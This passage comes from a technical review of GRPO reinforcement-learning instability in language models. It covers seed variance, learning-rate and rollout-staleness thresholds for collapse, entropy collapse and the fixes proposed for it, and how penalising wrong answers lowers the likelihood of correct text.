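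| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | Qwen3.5-9B, visual reasoning (DAPO) | 3 | 84.64, 84.18, 84.79 |
| *WinDOM* | Locating screen elements | 3 | Within 0.9 points of one another |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 1B, school arithmetic | 2 | 47.0, 50.3 |

Evidence for larger models is less detailed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to carry out machine-learning tasks. With a reward for the final outcome only, three seeds averaged 47.9 percent, close to the 48.0 percent in their main experiment, so probably none of them collapsed. All three started from the same fine-tuned model, so any differences between them arose during reinforcement learning. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, report that their main result, a trade-off between slow programs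 and incorrect ones, recurred across seeds at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Recipes clearly differ in how often they collapse. The spread between repeated runs can be half a point or 39 points, and if every recipe had Countdown's even odds of failure, all 20 runs in the table would survive only about once in a million tries. Three clean runs are still weak evidence of how often any one recipe collapses. The published repeats probably also favour stable recipes, since a team is more likely to pay to repeat a baseline that works.

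Whether repeated runs agree also depends on when training stops. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in ten successive campaigns of up to 20 steps, stopping each campaign early if performance had peaked. Two of the three seeds finished 2.7 and 3.7 points above matching runs without early stopping. The third scored 0.0 percent in the tenth campaign. The paper describes that run as clean through the ninth, although its score had already fallen from 64.8 percent in the seventh campaign to 33 or 34 percent in the eighth and ninth. By that description, none of the three seeds would have counted as a collapse if the experiment had ended after nine campaigns.

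Models with similar scores can also behave differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Three runs with the same accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the effect changed direction with the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

### The learning rate as a switch

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and raising it can turn a stable recipe into one that fails every time. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. After learning the tasks by imitation, the model succeeded in 49.1 percent of 55 test episodes. They then ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate, KL weight,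 seed, starting model and clipping range.

Nine runs left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, six made it worse and three collapsed. Without a KL penalty, success depended on the learning rate as follows:

- at 3×10⁻⁶ it was 52.7 percent, which is not distinguishable from the starting model;
- at 5×10⁻⁶ it was 49.1 percent;
- at 1×10⁻⁵ it was 33.3 percent, pooled over three seeds;
- at 2×10⁻⁵ it was zero, for both seeds.

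The failed runs produced invalid actions rather than ending tasks early to game the reward. The training code was not at fault, because the same recipe raised success from 20 to 42 percent on ten other tasks. The model could already solve those tasks more often by sampling than by taking its most likely action.

The damage at 2×10⁻⁵ differed in kind from the damage at 1×10⁻⁵. Gan and colleagues put parts of the original model back into each trained model. In the model trained at 1×10⁻⁵, restoring only the attention layers raised success on a subset of harder tasks from 11 to 37 percent, and restoring only the feed-forward layers raised it to 40 percent. In the model trained at 2×10⁻⁵, restoring any single part made little difference, and performance recovered only when all of them were restored together. So, at least in this model, a moderately damaged run is not simply an earlier stage of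 a collapsed one.

Two changes prevented lasting collapse at the high learning rate. With a KL weight of 0.05, the run at 2×10⁻⁵ again scored 49.1 percent, but it succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as the starting model, so the penalty seems to have prevented any useful change as well as collapse. With a schedule that gradually raised the learning rate and then lowered it, runs dipped and recovered but still did not improve on the starting model. Larger groups of 16 or 32 rollouts made the agent collapse sooner at a high rate, consistent with what Jin and colleagues saw in their search agents.

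One configuration had appeared to beat the starting model, but it averaged 49.7 percent over six training seeds, so the gain had come from a lucky seed.

On school arithmetic, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found a milder version of the same pattern. At a rate of 3×10⁻⁵, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell by 10 points, while at 3×10⁻⁶ the model was still improving when the 80-step test ended. This sweep used one seed per rate.

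### Stale rollouts and the time to collapse

Song and colleagues ran the most systematic sweep, using asynchronous training. A synchronous trainer waits for the slowest rollout before each update, which leaves hardware idle. An asynchronous system keeps generating rollouts with an older copy of the policy while the trainer continues updating. Staleness is the number of updates by which that copy lags behind the trainer. In this experiment, the system copied the trainer's current weights to the older copy every *S* updates, so staleness rose from zero to *S* − 1 and then reset.

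They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using plain GRPO with no correction for staleness beyond its usual clipping. They crossed three values of *S* with four constant learning rates *η*. The outcomes were identical for the two models. Each entry gives the update at which they recorded the collapse:

| | *η* = 10⁻⁶ | *η* = 5×10⁻⁷ | *η* = 2×10⁻⁷ | *η* = 10⁻⁷ |
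|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| *S* = 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| *S* = 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Two regularities stand out. Whether a run collapses depends on the product *Sη*. All runs with a product of 1.6×10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and all runs with a product of 3.2×10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Further runs of the 3B model at *S* = 32 narrowed the gap, since a product of 2.56×10⁻⁶ was still stable after about 1,400 updates. When a run collapses depends on the learning rate alone:

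$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

A run with *S* = 16 and *η* = 4×10⁻⁷ has a product of 6.4×10⁻⁶, well above the boundary, and the formula predicts a collapse at update 80. Halving the learning rate gives a product of 3.2×10⁻⁶, still above the boundary, and moves the predicted collapse to update 160. Someone who watched this second run for only 150 updates would think the lower rate had solved the problem. Halving the rate again gives a product of 1.6×10⁻⁶, which is below the boundary, so the run is stable. The formula applies only to runs above the boundary, so the collapse it would give at update 320 does not occur.

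Lowering the learning rate can therefore either prevent a run's failure or only postpone it, and a short test cannot show which has happened. The early training curves may not show it either. Song and colleagues measured how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous one. Near the boundary, this alignment first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped.

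The recorded times can only be multiples of *S*, so they look more regular than the actual failure times. At *S* = 32 and *η* = 10⁻⁶, "32" means that the first refreshed copy of the policy had already failed, and the failure could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Together, the entries are consistent with a constant anywhere between 2.88×10⁻⁵ and 3.2×10⁻⁵.

The constant also varies with the setup, so a trainer would have to measure it for each new one. Runs of Qwen3-8B, trained on different mathematics problems at *S* = 16, collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320, which gives 6.4×10⁻⁵/*η*, twice the Llama value. At *η* = 10⁻⁷, that model was stable for about 800 updates. All these runs kept the learning rate fixed, whereas many recipes lower it over time.

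Song and colleagues propose a mechanism for both regularities. Between refreshes of the sampling copy, each update moves the trained policy further from it by an amount roughly proportional to *η*, so the distance just before the next refresh is roughly proportional to *Sη*. They prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most a multiple of that distance. The proof does not constrain the error's direction. If the error pushes the weights further in the direction they have just moved, it reinforces the drift. In their model, this feedback dies out when *Sη* is small and sustains itself above a threshold.

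The timing comes from the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales updates so that their size depends little on the size of the gradient. When weights drift steadily in one direction, the distance they move is therefore roughly proportional to *ηt*, the learning rate times the number of steps. If the run fails once the weights have moved too far for GRPO's objective to remain reliable, *ηt* will be about the same at every collapse. Staleness determines whether the drift starts but has little effect on its speed. Below the staleness threshold, successive steps partly cancel, and a run can last far longer than the formula suggests.

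This account fits the data, but it depends on the error from stale rollouts pointing in the direction the weights have recently moved. Song and colleagues did not measure whether it does, and they list this among the checks still needed. The mechanism also cannot explain collapses in fully synchronous training, where the copy of the model used for sampling is never out of date.

Song and colleagues repeated part of the sweep with different seeds, which helps separate luck from configuration. With the 3B model at *S* = 32, they ran three seeds at each of the four original learning rates. At each rate, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, and their average rewards before the collapse agreed to within 0.02. At 2×10⁻⁷, the reward fell in two stages for all three seeds. They also ran three seeds at each of four lower rates, from 5×10⁻⁸ to 8×10⁻⁸, and all of these runs were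 stable for 500 updates.

Three runs at one setting would give only a wide interval for its collapse rate, but the pattern across settings is much stronger evidence. All twelve runs above the learning-rate boundary collapsed, and none of the twelve below it did. If the learning rate had no effect, the chance of all twelve collapses falling above the boundary would be about 1 in 2.7 million. A sweep across a suspected boundary can therefore be far more informative than the same number of runs at one configuration.

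### Why seeds agree in one study and split in another

The studies are compatible if each recipe has a threshold beyond which training becomes unstable. All seeds would train stably far below that threshold and collapse far above it. Close to it, the order of the data or a few lucky rollouts could decide whether a run collapses. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

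The asynchronous sweep limits how wide such a zone of mixed outcomes can be. Its closest stable and collapsing settings, with products of 2.56×10⁻⁶ and 3.2×10⁻⁶, are 25 percent apart, and the seeds agreed at each setting. If Countdown's seeds split because its recipe was near a threshold, then either the recipe was very close to that threshold or Countdown's zone of mixed outcomes was wider.

Batch size is a reason to expect a wider zone. Song and colleagues used 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts per update, so much of the randomness averaged out. Pant and colleagues list a batch of four per device, accumulated over four steps, which comes to 16 or 64 rollouts per device, depending on whether the four are rollouts or prompts. On a single device, the random part of each update would be roughly six to eleven times as large as in Song and colleagues' runs. But batch size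 cannot be the whole explanation, because the two diverging runs in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* used batches of 1,024 with eight rollouts per prompt.

The Countdown results could also be explained without a threshold. After 100 updates, even the model with the adaptive curriculum solved almost nothing beyond the two-number puzzles. If a puzzle has a 5 percent chance of success, a group of four rollouts contains both a success and a failure only 19 percent of the time, and the other groups give no learning signal. A plain GRPO run that happened to find few early successes might therefore never have started learning. Starting with easy puzzles would protect against this, which is consistent with the curricula's better results. If so, the two runs at 7.7 percent failed to learn rather than collapsing in the usual sense.

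Training curves for those two runs would show whether they failed from the start or broke down later. Testing the threshold idea would require more seeds. One experiment would repeat the asynchronous setup at *S* = 32 with 20 seeds at each of several learning rates between 8×10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. If the idea is right, the share of collapsed runs should rise from none to all across that range, and the rise should be more gradual with smaller batches. Another experiment would run Countdown with 20 seeds each at the original learning rate, a third of it and three times it. Nearly all runs should survive at the lowest rate and fail at the highest. If about half fail at every rate, the cause is more likely to be the starting weights or early luck. One of the plain Countdown runs took 10.8 hours, so all 60 would take about 650 hours of training. With 20 runs per setting, ten collapses would still leave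 a confidence interval of 27 to 73 percent for the collapse rate.

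## Experiments on lost variety: entropy collapse and the fixes credited with preventing it

GRPO learns only from groups in which some rollouts score better than others. The failed Countdown runs may have had too few such groups because the model rarely found a right answer. A policy can also stop producing such groups if it becomes too consistent, as happens in entropy collapse. Many proposed changes to GRPO are meant to prevent this collapse.

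### Why reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy

At each position, the network gives every candidate token *v* a raw score *z*ᵥ, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, πᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ)/Σ exp(*z*ᵤ), so raising one logit takes probability away from all the other tokens. Suppose the policy sampled token *a*, and its rollout received advantage *A*. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, show that when clipping has no effect, an update of size *η* changes the logits at that position by

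$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[v=a]-\pi_v)$$

where the indicator is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. With a positive advantage, the sampled token's logit rises and every other logit falls in proportion to its probability.

Consider a position with four candidates that have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.94 nats. The table gives the entropy after one update with *ηA* equal to 1 or −1, a far larger step than real training takes:

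| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The likely one | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| One of the rare ones | 1.23 | 0.59 |

Reinforcing the likely token or penalising a rare one makes the peak higher and lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare token or penalising the likely one takes probability from the peak and raises entropy. In this example, penalising a rare token lowers entropy the most. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly divides updates into two kinds that lower entropy and two that raise it.

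The policy samples likely tokens more often, but this alone does not make entropy fall. Luo and colleagues prove that if advantages had nothing to do with which token the policy chose, the frequent small decreases and the occasional large increases would cancel on average. Entropy falls when the likely tokens also tend to earn the higher advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

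$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi_a,\;\pi_a A_a\big)$$

In the example, suppose the likely token leads to a right answer 80 percent of the time and each rare token does so 40 percent of the time. The average success rate is 68 percent, so the advantages are +0.12 and −0.28 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The covariance is 0.046, and a small update lowers entropy by about 0.046*η*. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would rise by the same amount. A policy whose preferences are mostly right therefore loses entropy as it learns.

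This derivation treats the logits at each position as separate parameters, whereas a real network shares its weights across all positions. Cui and colleagues therefore checked the result in a GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the curve of entropy lost per step. Easy prompts had a higher covariance than hard ones.

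*UloRL* (2025) tested part of the explanation more directly by removing some of the suspected updates, those on tokens in correct answers to which the policy already gave a probability above 99 percent. Entropy fell in all three models under ordinary training and rose when those tokens were excluded.

The loss of entropy also reinforces itself, because as the distribution becomes more peaked, the policy samples fewer of the rare tokens that would raise entropy if rewarded.

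### The trade between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain. By step 800, both figures were above 93 percent.

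They found that one curve fitted the relationship between accuracy *R* and entropy *H* within each setting:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a*. With made-up values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, accuracy is about 15 percent at an entropy of 0.8 nats, 38 percent at 0.1 and 40 percent at zero. Once entropy has fallen to 0.1, further training can add only about two points.

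Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms, including GRPO, followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

Read literally, the formula gives lower accuracy at higher entropy, so it does not imply that raising entropy would raise accuracy. It describes runs without a fix, in which entropy falls while the model learns, and a simple curve will often fit two quantities that both change quickly and then level off. A fix has to move the run onto a different curve with a higher accuracy ceiling. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other teams saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with data the policy had not generated.

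The timing of entropy loss may matter more than how much entropy is left at the end of training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs with lower entropy throughout training performed worse, but runs whose entropy differed only in the final steps performed about equally well.

None of these findings describe a collapse in task performance. The accuracy of Cui and colleagues' models stopped rising but did not fall sharply. Most of the evidence for the fixes below is a higher final score, which shows that a fix helped the model learn more but not that it prevented a collapse.

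### Wider clipping and filtered prompts

To counter falling entropy, *DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. A token at probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 before it is clipped, instead of 0.012. The difference is small in one batch but can compound over many. The tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2, so the old limit mostly held back tokens whose rise would have increased entropy. *DAPO* left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

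*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper clipping limit altogether raised entropy, while removing the lower one reduced it. Clipping can therefore cause entropy loss as well as help control it.

*DAPO* reports an ablation that added one change at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. Clip-Higher raised accuracy from 36 to 38 percent. Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong with groups that have mixed results, was added last and raised accuracy from 42 to 50 percent. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

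Dynamic sampling addresses a consequence of lost variety, the growing share of unanimous groups. It evidently does not prevent entropy collapse, since Cui and colleagues also filtered out prompts with unanimous groups, and entropy still fell almost to zero in all their runs.

*DAPO* used Clip-Higher with 16 updates per batch. Luo and colleagues point out that when every update uses fresh rollouts, the importance ratio stays near 1, so raising the limit has almost no effect.

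### Restricting a few tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the covariance itself. For each token in the batch, both methods multiply the deviation of its log-probability from the batch average by the deviation of its advantage from the average. The tokens with the highest products contribute most to the covariance.

Clip-Cov picks a few of these tokens at random and ignores their gradients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives Clip-Cov's original settings as 0.02 percent of all tokens, chosen from those with values between 1 and 5. KL-Cov instead takes the tokens with the highest values and penalises the policy for moving away from the distribution they were sampled from. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists the same share of tokens for KL-Cov and a penalty weight of 1.

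With these settings and a mean entropy of 0.3 nats, Clip-Cov would mostly protect rare tokens from being pushed down further, although these methods are commonly described as restraining tokens that are both likely and successful. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about −*H*, so even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above the average. The highest possible advantage with eight rollouts is 2.65, so that token's value is at most about 0.8, below Clip-Cov's lower bound of 1. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58) ≈ 2.5, well inside the range. Pushing down rare tokens is the kind of update that lowered entropy most in the four-token example.

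verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page that Cui and colleagues wrote for the open-source training framework verl, compares the methods on seven sets of problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average score (percent) | Qwen2.5-32B, average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After the baseline's entropy had levelled off, entropy with KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Other teams measured smaller gains from the method. In *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by only 0.2 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The large benefit at 32 billion parameters may be real, but it was reported by the team that invented the method, and the comparison gives a single score for each setting.

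When every rollout for a prompt fails, that paper's own method, UEC-RL, samples a larger group at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution. It keeps the successful rollouts, then trains on good rollouts repeatedly to bring entropy back down. UEC-RL scored 3.3 points above GRPO on the Qwen model and 1.4 points above it on the Llama model.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy targets

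The oldest remedy is to add an entropy bonus, *αH*, to the training objective, which rewards uncertainty directly. Cui and colleagues found that simple versions did not work for reasoning models. The bonus encourages every token that is rarer than average for its position, including thousands that make no sense there. Its weight also stays fixed throughout training, although the pressure that lowers entropy changes. When all responses in a group receive the same reward, only the bonus changes the policy.

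Adaptive methods adjust the weight during training. One version, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), changes it continually to keep entropy above a threshold, set to the model's own entropy on 1,000 prompts before training (about 0.37 nats). Tying the threshold to the starting model makes sense because healthy entropy differs so much between models, but the method still encourages uncertainty everywhere.

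Two methods from June 2026 also choose where to intervene. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets positions where the policy has several plausible alternatives. It ignores the improbable tail of the distribution and gives more weight to positions where the remaining entropy is high and the top two candidates are close in probability. It applies a small bonus at the selected positions and adds a penalty if average entropy there falls below a set fraction of its initial value.

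Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 720 updates and scored it by majority vote over several answers to each question. The full method averaged 41.6 percent accuracy, compared with 35.5 for GRPO and 38.7 for an adaptive entropy bonus. Accuracy dropped to 38.8 without the floor on entropy and to 38.3 without the selection of positions, so each part seems to contribute. On single answers, the method barely beat the adaptive bonus, with 32.7 percent against 32.4. The team used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint from each run, so a late collapse would not necessarily show in any of these scores.

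Luo and colleagues adjust the advantages instead of adding a bonus. Their method, STARE, gives extra weight to the rarest tokens among those with positive advantages. One version also reduces the weight of the rarest tokens with negative advantages. Both changes apply only while the batch's mean entropy is below a target. A small adjustment can be enough because the opposing effects on entropy already nearly cancel. Luo and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the extra weight needed to reverse the fall in entropy shrinks towards zero as responses get longer.

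STARE kept entropy within its target band for more than 5,000 steps on 7-billion-parameter models and more than 1,500 steps on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. These are some of the longest runs with deliberately controlled entropy. STARE also beat DAPO by 4 to 8 percent on two sets of competition problems.

### Five versions of one search agent

Verma tried several of these remedies in turn on a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Verma ran each of the five versions with a single seed, so any difference between two of them could be partly luck.

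The first version had no entropy control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, and its rollouts became so similar that learning stalled. The run did not crash, and its reward curve could have been mistaken for an ordinary plateau.

For the second and third versions, Verma added an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. A weak bonus let entropy fall as before, and a strong one produced an entropy explosion, in which the agent wrote incoherent text. Verma found no value between them that stayed balanced for a whole run. (Penalties for wrong answers can also make entropy explode without any bonus.)

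The fourth version used only the higher upper clipping limit. Entropy looked stable for a few hundred steps and then fell in the same way, so in a shorter test the problem would have looked solved.

The fifth version kept the higher limit, dropped the bonus and added Clip-Cov with the original settings. Entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. It was still drifting down towards 0.64 nats at step 750, though Verma had first thought it had settled at 0.73. Accuracy improved by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another between steps 500 and 750, so the slow decline in entropy was not harmful over that period.

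Verma credits Clip-Cov with this recovery, but the runs give only modest support. The fifth version's entropy was more than three times the first version's starting entropy, so Clip-Cov did not simply preserve the existing entropy. Verma also reports an ablation without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy fluctuated. If that run is comparable, Clip-Cov may have made learning steadier without being needed to prevent entropy collapse. A later variant that used Clip-Cov did well at first, but its response length eventually collapsed.

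Four further runs separately scored each part of the reward, such as answer accuracy and search cost, but none did better than the fifth version. In these runs, the number of search turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell, which could serve as an early warning. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold that comes only from these runs.

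### How long the fixes held

Clip-Cov looks less reliable in a longer test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) trained 3B and 7B models using several entropy-control methods. The 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses ran to the token limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

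Around the time of the failure, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens that met Clip-Cov's criterion. Once nearly every rollout fails, GRPO and Clip-Cov can do little to restore the policy, which explains why the model did not recover but not why it failed in the first place. At the end of training, KL-Cov had the highest average score of the 7B models and Clip-Cov had the highest of the 3B models, so the failure does not discredit covariance methods in general.

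Reusing old rollouts can also postpone entropy loss. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) stored past groups of rollouts and reused those the model could still learn from and that were not too far from the current policy. Compared with a GRPO run at the same training score, its run entered the low-entropy range later but did not avoid it.

| Fix | Longest test in which it held | Test in which it failed or only delayed the loss |
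|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | 4,380 steps (He and colleagues) | A few hundred steps (Verma, fourth version) |
| Fixed entropy bonus | — | No stable weight (Verma, second and third versions) |
| Clip-Cov | Full run, judged by final accuracy (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, 3B) | Accuracy lost between steps 3,600 and 4,000 (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, 7B) |
| KL-Cov | Full run, judged by final accuracy (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, 7B) | — |
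| STARE | Over 5,000 steps (Luo and colleagues, 7B) | — |
| Selective replay | — | Later onset of low entropy (Park and Chang) |

An empty cell in the last column may only mean that nobody has run the method for long enough or on a harder task. The first row also overstates the evidence for Clip-Higher. He and colleagues had no matching run with the usual clipping limit, so entropy might have stayed up without Clip-Higher. STARE has the best record for controlling entropy itself, though all of that evidence comes from its inventors.

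### Whether lost entropy explains the crashes

Training often succeeds despite low entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a GRPO variant called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on but still finished with 61 percent on MATH-500 at 3 billion parameters and 71 percent at 7 billion. The 7B result was six points below the best 7B model, but far from a collapse. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher, and the paper concludes that average entropy is an ambiguous diagnostic. Low entropy can mean that a policy has settled on good reasoning or that it has stopped looking for better reasoning, and accuracy on new problems helps distinguish the two.

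*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considered entropy collapse as the cause of crashes. In experiments training agents on the WebShop shopping task and the Sokoban box puzzle, GRPO crashed in three of five combinations of model and task. It crashed most often on WebShop with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote out long reasoning. The same model finished normally with its reasoning turned off.

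They suspected that dividing by the standard deviation made the advantages fluctuate and drove entropy down. Removing the division did not help, and removing the KL penalty had little effect. Using more questions with fewer rollouts each only delayed the crash. They plotted the spread of rewards during training and concluded that entropy collapse was probably not the main problem.

This is weaker evidence against the entropy explanation than it first appears, because the spread of rewards doesn't measure token entropy. Varied responses can all fail, and nearly identical ones can get different scores because of a single step. Li and colleagues also did not try a method that raises entropy directly. Their experiment mainly rules out the standard deviation as the cause. Recording token entropy in the steps before each crash would have been a better test.

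Both versions of PPO that Li and colleagues tried finished training the Qwen3 model on the same task with its reasoning on, at average rewards of 0.54 and 0.55. They attribute GRPO's crashes to its giving every turn in an episode the same advantage, which leads the model to overtrain on easy turns. PPO's critic can evaluate turns separately. But the PPO runs also used 16 times as many distinct questions per batch for the same number of rollouts, so the critic may not be the only reason they finished.

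## Experiments on penalising wrong answers: how correct text becomes unlikely and gibberish follows

Because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, penalising a search agent for misreading a document also makes the search that found it less likely. To estimate how often this happens, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, counted a search step in a failed rollout as probably correct if successful rollouts for the same question had also retrieved all of its documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44 percent of the penalised steps met this test. Several teams suspect that such penalties on correct steps eventually cause search agents to produce gibberish.

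### How a penalty spreads to correct text

Deng and colleagues show two rollouts responding to the question of who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league. Both use nearly the same search query and retrieve nearly the same passages. One answers "North Queensland Cowboys". The other answers only "North Queensland", which exact-match scoring marks wrong.

Suppose both use the same 20-token query. If these two rollouts were the whole group, their advantages would be +1 and −1. The updates to the query would cancel, and only the probability of the answer's ending would change. Suppose the group also has three more rollouts, two that use the same query and also cut the name short, and one that reaches the right answer from a different query. Each correct rollout now gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The advantages on the shared query sum to 1.22 − 3 × 0.82 = −1.22, so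 it becomes less likely, although it found the right article.

The correct rollout that used this query gains probability at its last word but can lose probability at each of the 20 query tokens. Suppose each query token has probability 0.8 against a single alternative, the other query differs from this one starting at the first token, and the full and shortened names are equally likely. With the logit update from the section on entropy, a small step of size *η* changes the log-probability of the correct rollout by −2.35*η* over the query and by +1.84*η* at the final choice. The update therefore makes the rollout less likely overall, even though GRPO scored it as a success.

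Sampling accidents like this should partly cancel over many groups. In a real network, though, penalties also spread between different wordings and questions, because every token depends on the same weights. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, derived how strongly a penalised token in a wrong response pushes down a token in a correct one. The effect is proportional to

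$$\langle h^+,h^-\rangle\;\langle e^+-\pi^+,\;e^--\pi^-\rangle$$

where *h* is the network's internal representation of the text before each token, π is the next-token distribution at that point, and *e* is a vector with 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The plus and minus signs mark the correct and the wrong response. The first product is large when the network represents the two contexts similarly. The second is positive when the next token is the same in both, and it grows as that token becomes less probable. With one alternative in each place, it is 0.08 when the shared token has probability 0.8 and 1.28 when it has probability 0.2, which is 16 times as much.

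Correct responses also raise one another's probability in the same way, so a correct response becomes less likely only if the penalties lower its probability by more than the other correct responses raise it. The derivation ignores clipping and assumes that training can change the model's internal representations freely. The team uses the term lazy likelihood displacement for cases where correct responses gain little probability, or lose some, under an update that should have made them more likely. Deng and colleagues extended the theory to agents that use tools and added a feedback loop. Once correct text has become improbable, later penalties on similar text affect it more strongly, which lowers its probability further.

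Penalties don't directly favour nonsense, because the logit update moves a penalised token's probability mainly to plausible alternatives. Nonsense becomes likely only after penalties have made those alternatives unlikely too. *R³L* (2026) argues that this happens when failures dominate a group and the correct answer is too rare to absorb the freed probability, which then spreads across the vocabulary and raises entropy.

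### Three phases in a search agent

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with nearly the same settings as *Search-R1*. In one run, correct responses became less likely while the reward was still rising. They divide this run into three phases: stagnation, slow decay from about step 60, and a steep fall after about step 120 that ended in collapse.

These curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because the average log-probability of sampled text is the negative of its entropy. The fall in likelihood and the surge in entropy before the collapse are therefore nearly the same measurement, and the curves do not show whether one caused the other.

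A second experiment isolated the effect of a single GRPO update on the probability of correct rollouts. For each of the first 50 training questions, the researchers sampled eight rollouts and kept the question if some were correct and others wrong. They applied one update, measured the change, and restored the weights before the next question. With the model from steps 120 to 140, the correct rollouts became less likely for more than half of the questions. The GRPO update itself can therefore lower the probability of correct responses, at least when it is computed from one question at a time.

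Other measurements are consistent with the proposed mechanism but don't test it. By training step 140, about 60 percent of wrong rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout. The first step of a response, usually a search, was initially more probable than the second, but became less probable than the second around training step 110. The proposed mechanism should do the most damage to the first step, because correct and wrong rollouts are most alike at the start.

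Some outputs degenerated well before the reward reached zero. When asked to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model began with a sensible sentence but then produced phrases such as "hotrod literacy proving figures remembered". The environment rejected this turn as invalid. The model then sent a proper search query and answered "The first-person narrator" instead of Sam-I-Am.

Jin and colleagues did not make clear how many of their four GRPO runs failed. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, despite a small KL penalty. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) reports ten independent runs of the Search-R1 method and counts a run as collapsed if its score fell to near zero and did not recover. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000. Nine collapses in ten runs give a 95 percent confidence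 interval of about 55 to 99.7 percent for the collapse rate, so long runs with this recipe normally collapse.

### A penalty for losing likelihood

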